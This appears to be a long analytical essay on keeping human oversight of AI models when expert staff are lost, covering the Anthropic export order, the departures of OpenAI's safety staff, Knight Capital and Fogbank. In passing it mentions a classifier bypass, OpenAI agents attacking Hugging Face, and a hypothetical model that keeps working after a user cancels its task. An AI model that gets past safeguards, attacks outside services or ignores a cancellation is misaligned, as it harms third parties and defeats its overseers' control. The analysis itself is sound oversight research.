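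These arguments concern the public, but the best argument for restricting staff is the risk from insiders, which Just Security explains more fully than the officials did. Employees often work with versions that are more capable and less restricted than the public one. A person who tests whether a model can help with a chemical weapon may receive controlled information by running the test. A few employees could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards, and a foreign intelligence service that recruited one of them would not need a jailbreak.

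Nolan (2026) relays reports that worries about unauthorised Chinese access also contributed to the order. Mowshowitz cites later reporting that this was a confusion with a brief incident weeks earlier. The officials reportedly complained about the bypass and the company's response to it, without accusing any employee.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's first objection was to the evidence. The government had described the jailbreak only orally, and it seemed to consist of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. When Anthropic later checked Amazon's report, it found that less capable models could identify the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security.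 She told Axios that the researchers' requests were ones defenders ordinarily make.

One reply is that a bypass matters even if it yields nothing dangerous, because it shows that the safeguards can fail. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so getting a harmless request past them may not bring anyone closer to the dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz proposes an experiment that could settle the matter by testing whether the technique gets Fable 5 to help exploit a real, unrepaired weakness that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot. Without such a test, the evidence favours Anthropic's view of how severe this bypass was, but it does not rule out that someone would have found a worse one.

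The second objection was to the process. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants this done under a statute, through a fair and open procedure based on technical facts. A source close to the company says Anthropic told officials about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials claim Anthropic failed to honour the executive order of 2 June. But the order's testing process was voluntary and, according to Mowshowitz, not due to start until 31 July. He still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards.

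Neither side's argument about the bypass supports the ban on staff. Any customer could type Amazon's technique, so cutting off customers' access fully addressed it. Only the insider risk could justify barring Anthropic's foreign engineers, and citizenship is a poor test of that risk. The rule excludes a trusted safety engineer on a visa but allows a citizen who is in debt to a foreign government.

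### Vetting as a middle course

Just Security recommends a technology control plan, which arms makers and chip companies have long used. Such a plan sets out who may have access to which technology and on what conditions, and it includes staff screening. In an AI company, most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries. The few who could copy the weights or disable a safeguard would undergo the strictest checks, repeated over time. The company would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the responses.

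The people in that last group are often the ones who can repair a safeguard, since the same access serves both purposes. Slow vetting would leave a company short of the staff it needs in an emergency, unless it cleared enough of them in advance.

There are also legal obstacles. California requires an employer who commissions an outside background report to disclose the inquiry, obtain consent and let the employee request a copy. Those rules suit a reference check better than a counter-intelligence check. Some roles would still need a licence. Under separate arms-trade rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so companies might have to exclude them from certain weapons tests. That restriction would be far narrower than barring them from the models, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by Kahn, expected to drive many Chinese-born researchers back to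 China.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a period that ended on 3 October. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, in which case the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation. But the memorandum does not require companies to vet anyone or guarantee that vetted staff will keep their access. Vetting would have made no difference on 12 June, because the letter covered every foreign person, vetted or not. Vetting protects continuity only if a later order exempts the people who have passed.

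Outsiders cannot easily judge whether later rules will do so. According to Gold, an earlier proposal to ban foreigners from work on such models never reached a draft of the June executive order. White House officials have since discussed a voluntary review of new models with the leading companies, but the AI Now Institute reports that only the participants will see its details. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily.

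The armed forces depend on some models, and the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify these without the government's knowledge and approval. Even an engineer with clearance who knows how to correct a fault may therefore have to wait for permission.

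## OpenAI's dependence on its staff, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from models they knew how to repair. OpenAI has lost people because they resigned, moved to other work or were dismissed. Its board learned how much depended on the staff in November 2023, when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Over the next three years, OpenAI also lost many of its specialists in the long-term risks of AI and broke up several of the teams they had worked in.

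### The board's decision of November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI in 2023 and could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of the staff or of Microsoft, the company's largest investor. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the directors behind the decision. He later testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

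Employees responded in a letter, accusing the directors of endangering the non-profit's mission and threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed. Sutskever himself signed. After Altman's return, new directors soon replaced almost the entire board. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes three of the members who lost their seats as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

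The letter did not change the board's legal powers, but a chief executive can give orders only to people who still work for the company. If the signatories had left, the board would have kept the models' weights, the customers and the name, but lost the people who trained and repaired the models to Microsoft. The remaining staff, fewer than 200, could probably have switched the models off but could hardly have continued to develop or repair them. The directors wanted a working company under a different chief executive, which required far more people than a shutdown would have.

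Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have resigned. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job, and a signature does not show whether someone acted out of loyalty, fear for the company or pressure from colleagues. Their threat was credible largely because they could get jobs elsewhere.

The board may also have handled the removal badly. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) summarises the account in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees. In Hao's account, Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, were the main people behind the removal, but they moved too slowly and failed to win over key executives. Better preparation might have saved the decision, but it would have consisted largely of winning over the staff, so the board would still have depended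 on them.

### Where the safety teams' work went

OpenAI had begun dividing its safety work before the crisis. Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a successor. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), three teams replaced his division: Safety Systems, which handled the safe release of models; Superalignment, which worked on aligning future smarter-than-human systems with human intentions; and Preparedness, which assessed new models for dangers. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* describes Preparedness as the main team for judging catastrophic risks and as responsible for the company's policy on them.

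In May 2024 Superalignment's two heads, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security for all its projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Goldman that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

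Kokotajlo said that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. He did not think the others had coordinated their departures and described them as people "individually giving up". His figures are an informed estimate from someone who still had friends at the company, and they leave out staff who worked on the safety of existing models. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, writes that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone, a broader claim than Kokotajlo's. In the reply Goldman quotes, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers.

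OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how the company and the rest of the world should prepare for AGI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, announced this in October 2024, along with his own departure. Its economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage said the other staff would join various teams but did not name them. He had objected to growing limits on what he could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed his plan to do independent research, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. An outside expert with early access could still warn the company about a fault but would no longer have any authority inside it.

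Murati left around the same time. Meyer cites earlier Fortune reporting that Murati often had to settle arguments between researchers who put safety first and the commercial team. That role was probably not in anyone's job description, so reassigning her staff would not have passed it on.

In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a team it had created in 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven employees moved to other teams and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Accounts of the team's work differ. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes the company's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that OpenAI called the team a support function that helped employees and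 the public understand its mission. If the second description is accurate, closing the team did little to reduce OpenAI's ability to stop or correct a model. Achiam left the company about six months later.

OpenAI then placed safety and research under a single vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported this on 11 July, the day OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. Nothing published connects the two events.

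On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relays the report, senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects, including biological and cyber risks, and the company called this streamlining. On 18 August OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

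Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its first version and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. He had led it for around five months and now studies the implications of self-improving AI. The Next Web kept its article, added OpenAI's denial and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both versions accept that specialists lead the separate subjects, but they differ on whether those specialists still form one team.

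Other senior staff left in 2026, a minority of them safety specialists. By August Business Insider had counted twelve departing executives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays the view that the company was finally clearing out weak leaders. The group ranged from the chief revenue officer to the head of ethics, so that view is weak evidence about any one of them. David Robinson, who left later in the year, had worked on the public documents describing OpenAI's models. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* gives no reason for his departure but quotes a message he wrote the month before, saying he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough".

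### Scattered knowledge or fewer single points of failure

Dissolving a team may scatter its members' knowledge and end their authority to object, but it may also protect the company from losing all its specialists at once. Both arguments appear in The Next Web's account of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

The case for a dedicated team is that its members can combine their findings and that outsiders know whom to hold responsible. An expert on biological weapons and an expert on hacking may each judge a model acceptable, while someone who reads both assessments might notice that the same weakness in its safeguards affects both areas. A team's objections also carry more weight than those of one specialist whose manager has a product to finish. If a specialist in biological risk joins a product team, her manager may give her other work, and after a year she may be a specialist in name only.

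One argument for spreading specialists out is that a central team can receive warnings that nobody acts on. Specialists who sit beside the engineers also see a new model earlier and can ask how it works. OpenAI's history provides another argument. Superalignment closed after its two heads resigned, AGI Readiness closed when Brundage left, and trust and safety broke up in 2023 after Willner's departure. Either these teams could not outlast their leaders or OpenAI did not want them to, and in both cases each team's standing in the company depended on its leaders.

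The Hugging Face incident gives neither arrangement much support. The Preparedness team was still in place, yet word of the agents' message board did not reach the people directing the repair, and the staff who had seen the board worked in separate groups. In a post about an earlier change of leadership, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a former employee complained of never being able to tell, even from inside, what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promises, or who was working on them.

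In early August, shortly after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. So the company could still restrain itself under the new arrangement. But this was an easy test, because nobody appears to have lost a job in the change and the people who knew how to assess such a model were still there. Restraint will be harder once several of them have left and their successors have never worked together.

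The published facts support a different judgement for each team. Superalignment fits the first reading best, because its leaders and several experienced researchers left the company. Two of them, Leike and OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman, joined Anthropic, so OpenAI could no longer call on their expertise in an emergency. AGI Readiness also fits the first reading, except for the economists, who had a named new head. If OpenAI's description is right, Preparedness comes closest to the second reading, because each subject has its own leader. All of these leaders report to Jain, who now has to combine their findings, so the single point of failure may have moved to Jain's post. A deputy who reads the same assessments and knows when to call a halt would reduce the risk.

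### Three dismissals after the Hugging Face investigation

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three more safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that examined the agents' conduct. He says a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Within a day, OpenAI had thus lost two of the people who knew most about how its agents had behaved.

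OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes an internal search for the source of a leak about model designs. Investigators asked to see messages on the researchers' phones and found that some had set their chats with an outside safety researcher to disappear. OpenAI says it had not approved the app they used, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, the company says it did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns and that it tolerates mistakes made in good faith.

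The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that policies for the investigation were still being developed while they worked on it. Wang's case concerned an executive's mailbox. She says she received access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and accidentally opened a sensitive message after the department failed to do so. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

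Outsiders cannot settle who is right while the findings of OpenAI's inquiry remain private. A developer has to protect its designs, and self-deleting messages make it harder to check whether an employee has leaked them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside auditors or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, because staff who don't know what is allowed will avoid anything that might be forbidden. An on-call engineer who notices something odd may hesitate to ask METR whether it has seen the same thing. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, which would also help the company enforce its rules. OpenAI says that it remains committed to having outside assessors work inside the company.

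### Sutskever's bunker

In 2023, some months before he voted to remove Altman, Sutskever told OpenAI's scientists, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to Hao's book. He added that going in would be optional. He reportedly expected governments around the world to intensely want such a powerful technology, so the core scientists would need physical protection.

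The account comes from people who were present. Hetzner and Ivanova asked Sutskever and OpenAI for comment outside normal hours, and neither replied. A researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who expected AGI to bring about "a rapture", so listeners may have heard the remark more as prophecy than as a construction plan. No plans, budget or list of occupants have become public. Taken literally, though, the remark was a proposal to protect key people from an event, such as an armed attack, that would also kill deputies working in the same offices.

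A shelter could keep the scientists alive and together, which would preserve their tacit knowledge. If a model behaved strangely during a crisis, the people best able to find the fault in its training could discuss it face to face, which is an advantage over relying on a written manual.

The scientists would also need a secure connection to the models, which run in data centres elsewhere, on electricity and networks that other people maintain. Without one, a bunker would preserve the scientists' knowledge but leave them unable to reach the models. Anyone who captured a data centre could cut the connection or copy the weights. The shelter wouldn't protect the occupants' authority either. A board could dismiss them while they were inside, and a government could forbid them to access the models, as the American government did with Anthropic's foreign staff in 2026. The shelter also wouldn't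 prevent resignations, through which OpenAI has lost far more people than through any attack.

Putting the core scientists in one place might make continuity worse, because a fire, an infection or a siege could remove all of them at once. The danger Sutskever described came from governments, so the shelter might protect the developers from lawful public authority as well as from foreign agents. If the scientists inside could keep a model running after a court or a minister ordered a halt, they would have escaped oversight. Two or more groups in separate places, each able to stop the system and answerable to someone outside, would keep more of the benefit with less of that risk.

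### The power to refuse

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in order to oppose the board that was supposed to oversee the company. They could use the same threat to support oversight, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their employer would want to negotiate. American labour law protects even two workers who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a formally recognised union. The essay argues that many safety questions, such as protection for whistleblowers and the staffing of safety teams, are also questions about working conditions.

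One of its examples is the looped transformer, a design that would leave less of a model's reasoning in a form that people can monitor. OpenAI's researchers could refuse to build it. If managers replied that Anthropic would build it first, organised staff at both companies could refuse together. The author admits that such a deal might be on the edge of legality, that other developers could still go ahead, and that the law would not protect employees who struck over a purely political demand. Some staff support slowing down. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition linked to the campaign for slower development, though signing it did not commit anyone to stop work.

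Employees have much more influence when many of them act at the same time. In 2023, more than 500 OpenAI employees threatened to leave together unless the old chief executive returned, and he was back within days. In 2024, about 14 of some 30 AGI safety specialists left one by one, and the company continued to shift towards products. The comparison is rough, because the larger group included the people who kept the whole business running, and its demand was easier to grant than a change of strategy. Still, a specialist who resigns alone gives up her access and authority and leaves the decision to those who stay, while members of a group that refuses a particular task keep their posts and can still intervene.

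A staff threat to quit can halt a dangerous project or bring down a board that wants to halt one, so it is not a safeguard in itself. Its value depends on what the staff refuse to do. Refusing to train or release a model usually leaves things as they were and gives others time to check, but refusing to carry out a halt, or threatening to leave unless the overseers go, removes a check while the system keeps running. This distinction would not have settled the 2023 dispute, because the board had not ordered a halt to any model and the signatories believed they were defending the company's mission. It does suggest that staff should need much stronger reasons to block a halt than to refuse to continue.

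Even a justified refusal to work can be dangerous if it leaves too few people to oversee the models. Hospitals keep emergency departments open during a strike, and AI staff who stopped work would likewise have to leave enough qualified people on call to shut down or repair the models already in use. They could agree with the company in advance on who would stay, and promise that none of those people would use the role to gain leverage in the dispute.

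The staff's leverage may not last. Astral Codex Ten expects that AI capable of improving itself could start to make researchers obsolete within a year or so. The forecast is uncertain, but a board that could replace most of its engineers with AI agents would have less to fear from a letter like the one in 2023. A chief executive who wanted to release an unsafe model would also need fewer people's consent.

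## Knight Capital and Fogbank: what happens when knowledge of a system is lost

Specialists who leave an AI company, as many have left OpenAI, take some of their understanding of its models with them, and the company's records may not contain everything a successor needs to repair a model. Two well-documented cases outside AI show what can follow. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software started a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight had kept the old program but no longer knew how it would behave. In the 2000s the US government struggled to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, even though its own plant had produced it in the 1980s and the warhead makers knew what they wanted from it.

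### The forgotten function at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its routing program, SMARS, took in "parent" orders and sent them to the exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. The program had to keep count of the shares it had already traded so that it would stop when the parent order was filled.

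*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the stock market regulator's findings on what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the share counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete if anything had started it.

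In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The programmers meant to replace Power Peg with new code. To switch on the new code, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on Power Peg. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. The flag then started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

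The scheme opened on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight employees, reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so there was time to investigate. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who remembered Power Peg might have wondered why a function out of use since 2003 appeared in an error message, while anyone else could have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

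### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders in rapid succession. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those companies, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

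As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw positions growing in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block further orders. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

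The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first step when a fault appears straight after it. But the incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the seven servers also read it as an instruction to start Power Peg, which spread the fault to every server. To foresee this, the team would have needed to know that the flag had changed its meaning and that Power Peg had lost its counter.

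Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have required none of this knowledge. Knight lacked a procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also had no automatic check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their limits. SMARS handled at least one per cent of all trading in listed American shares, and halting it would have interrupted service to other customers too. Without a rule, someone had to weigh that disruption against a loss of unknown size within minutes. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position in June 2026, when they could have stopped a test but had no rule that made uncertainty a reason to do so.

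The SEC attributed the losses to missing controls and procedures, and did not find that Knight had lost the people who understood Power Peg. A check by a second technician would probably have revealed the missed server, and a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped by itself. To that extent, the case supports relying on written procedures rather than on experts' memories.

Knight did have some procedures, but they missed the problem. In 2011 its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of those controls left out an important trading group, and later reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting it. In October 2011 a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight took steps to prevent that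 mistake from recurring but did not ask what other leftovers its systems might contain. A checklist covers only the failures its writers think of, and nobody at Knight seems to have thought of Power Peg.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under a rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013). The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software and responded to incidents.

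### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material whose composition and manufacturing method the US government keeps secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee produced it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. After production ended, the government dismantled the buildings except for a pilot plant that had made small test quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, started a programme to extend the W76's life by decades, which required new Fogbank.

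The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. NNSA knew this from the start and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that would be easier to make.

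NNSA carried out none of this as planned. The factory opened about a year late. It was the first new production building at Y-12 in 30 years, and NNSA and the contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme warned headquarters of the danger but had no authority over the construction. The pilot plant worked on Fogbank from 2000 until 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and did some more work from 2004. NNSA had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The Navy also preferred the original, which was proven in nuclear tests. Yet NNSA had written in its review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

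In March 2007 NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It launched "Code Blue", an effort that gave Fogbank priority at the design laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA told the public in 2009 that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

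The problems cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on repairing the production process and $23 million on a substitute, on which it had resumed work in 2007. Some accounts put the total at $92 million because they count the substitute twice. The remaining $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble, so that their know-how would not be lost as well.

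### The missing impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the nuclear parts of the W76, described the cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in its own journal. In the original process, one ingredient still contained an impurity after purification. The impurity slightly changed the structure of the material, and a later production step depended on that change. The new factory's better purification method removed more of the impurity, which made the Fogbank worse. According to MSDN Magazine (2016), a Microsoft publication for software developers, the engineers spent months trying to understand why the material did not perform as it should.

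The new team had therefore followed every part of the old process that anyone had thought important. Once the investigators understood what the impurity did, they worked out how much the material needed, added it in a separate step and measured it. They came to understand Fogbank better than the people who had first made it.

The original makers had never documented, tested or controlled the impurity, so they probably did not know that it mattered. If so, better manuals would have omitted it, and the retired workers could not have told their successors about it. The impurity might have been preserved if the factory had never stopped production or changed how it purified the ingredient. Keeping experienced staff can help in a similar way, because people used to a process tend to repeat it, including the parts whose purpose they do not know. But they might still have approved a cleaner ingredient.

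### Can a technology be uninvented?

Five years before NNSA started its search for the old process, University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend on knowledge that cannot be found on paper. They drew on the history of the weapons' spread and on designers' recollections. They contrasted this tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, in the definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy.

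If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the argument goes, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A later generation could still build them, but the task would partly resemble inventing them the first time. As The Independent put it at the time, some laboratory procedures are so specific that even an experienced scientist must learn them face to face or go through a long period of trial and error.

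Some of the knowledge needed to do a job is hard to record. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an employee named Overmyer who records colleagues talking about the "art and craft" of their jobs. She says that after 40 years, a machinist knows how a part smells when it is right and how the sparks should look. A recording cannot convey that smell, and Overmyer says that newcomers need hands-on work and collaboration.

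Fogbank only partly supports this argument. The new team had to relearn the process by trial and error, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected. But their paper is mainly about designers, and Fogbank was a manufacturing problem. The decisive fact was also probably not tacit knowledge for anyone, since tacit knowledge must at least be something a person can use.

An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to build it. When they wanted a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers worked out the result for them. The experiment shows that capable newcomers can get far with written knowledge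 and reliable feedback, but not that experts are dispensable.

Other critics think Fogbank is more an example of bad management than of lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's report as suggesting that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also writes that NNSA managed the production badly. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes from the Los Alamos article that Fogbank needed only some emphasis on restarting production.

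These writers were taking part in a political dispute. Supporters of new warheads had used Fogbank as evidence that the government could not maintain the old ones, so opponents had a reason to play the problem down. GAO's findings still give them considerable support. The factory opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the extra cost and time if it had followed its own plan. But that plan already included a new factory and two years of practice. Good management could have made the loss of knowledge less disruptive, but the loss would still have been expensive.

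### Records, rehearsal and redesign

Nuclear laboratories have tried to write down what their experts know. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that weapons scientists had set up a Knowledge Preservation Project because they feared that Cold War skills were fading. Five years later, NNSA still had few records of how to make Fogbank. Los Alamos National Laboratory is building a searchable database of documents from Rocky Flats, a former plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for warheads. The laboratory says the work will take several years but is already saving money. Old records can evidently be valuable, but someone who understands the subject has to organise them before they are usable.

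Rehearsal can reveal what the records leave out. NNSA learned even from its limited work in the pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of Fogbank. More practice might have uncovered the problem with the final batches while there was still time to solve it. If Knight had rehearsed removing the new code on a copy of its system, with flagged orders, it could have discovered that the removal would start Power Peg.

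A third approach is to replace the part that nobody understands. NNSA's substitute would have made the old recipe unnecessary, and by 2007 computer models had improved enough to make this realistic. Engineers still had to show that the warhead would work with the new material, but the United States had ended underground nuclear tests in 1992. Knight's redesign was much simpler in principle because it only had to delete the old function. It failed because one server kept the old code after the flag's meaning had changed everywhere else.

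### What carries over to AI models

AI developers have a great advantage over the makers of Fogbank because they can copy a model's weights and code exactly. If every researcher left, the copies would still run, and no one would have to rediscover how to produce the same model. But a copy also preserves the model's faults and comes with no explanation of them. Knight had kept the Power Peg code, which is why the function could start again after nine years.

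Correcting the weights is more like making new Fogbank, because the developer may have to train the model again. The developer can store the training data, software and settings. Modern programming tools also keep a history of changes that a 1980s factory could hardly have matched. These files show what the first team did, but they may not show why it chose one dataset over another, which alternatives it tried and rejected, or which choices nobody thought about. According to MSDN Magazine, this context starts to disappear almost as soon as work on a software project stops, and even a large investment in documentation cannot capture all of it.

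An invented example shows how a Fogbank problem could arise in AI. A new team retrains a model to fix its bad financial advice and also removes duplicates from the training data. These include thousands of copies of conversations in which an assistant stops work as soon as a user tells it to. The first team had left them in because it was short of time, and never noticed that the repetition made the model stop so reliably. The new model gives good financial advice but sometimes finishes a task after the user has cancelled it. The new team could not have learned of this risk from the records, because the first team had never deliberately used the duplicates to make the model stop.

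However, the new team could discover the fault before releasing the model. It can run as many tests as its resources allow on a copy with no connection to customers. Knight's staff, by contrast, experimented in a live market, and the warhead designers could not run a nuclear test. Testing can therefore replace part of the lost knowledge if someone thinks of the right test. If the new team checks only financial advice, the model will pass. A member of the original team might remember other habits the model once had to learn and suggest testing those too.

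Knight's failed repair also illustrates the risk of returning to an older version of a model, which is often the quickest remedy for people who do not understand a fault. The older version may have been safe with the tools and permissions it had at the time. But if engineers have since given its agents access to payments, or changed what a setting means, they will be running the old model in conditions nobody has tested it in. They can reduce this risk by saving the matching software and permissions with each version, and by practising the return before they need it.

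Stopping the model would usually take much less knowledge than correcting it, as it would have at Knight. With the model offline, the developer has time for some of the slow relearning that Fogbank required. Relearning is much harder if customers cannot do without the model in the meantime, or if the developer has let AI do so much of the engineering that its remaining staff have little experience to build on.

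## What overseers still learn when AI does the engineering

Engineers learn how a system behaves largely by building and repairing it. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude now does much of that work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's shared codebase, and in August it "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. People still set the goals and supervise. If they ever have to correct a model that Claude helped to build, they will have to rely on what they have learned from supervising.

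### What the two figures measure

The first figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is the share of lines of code written by Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic considers its count cautious because it misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. Company leaders who also count scripts and experiments put the share at 90 per cent or more. In January a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

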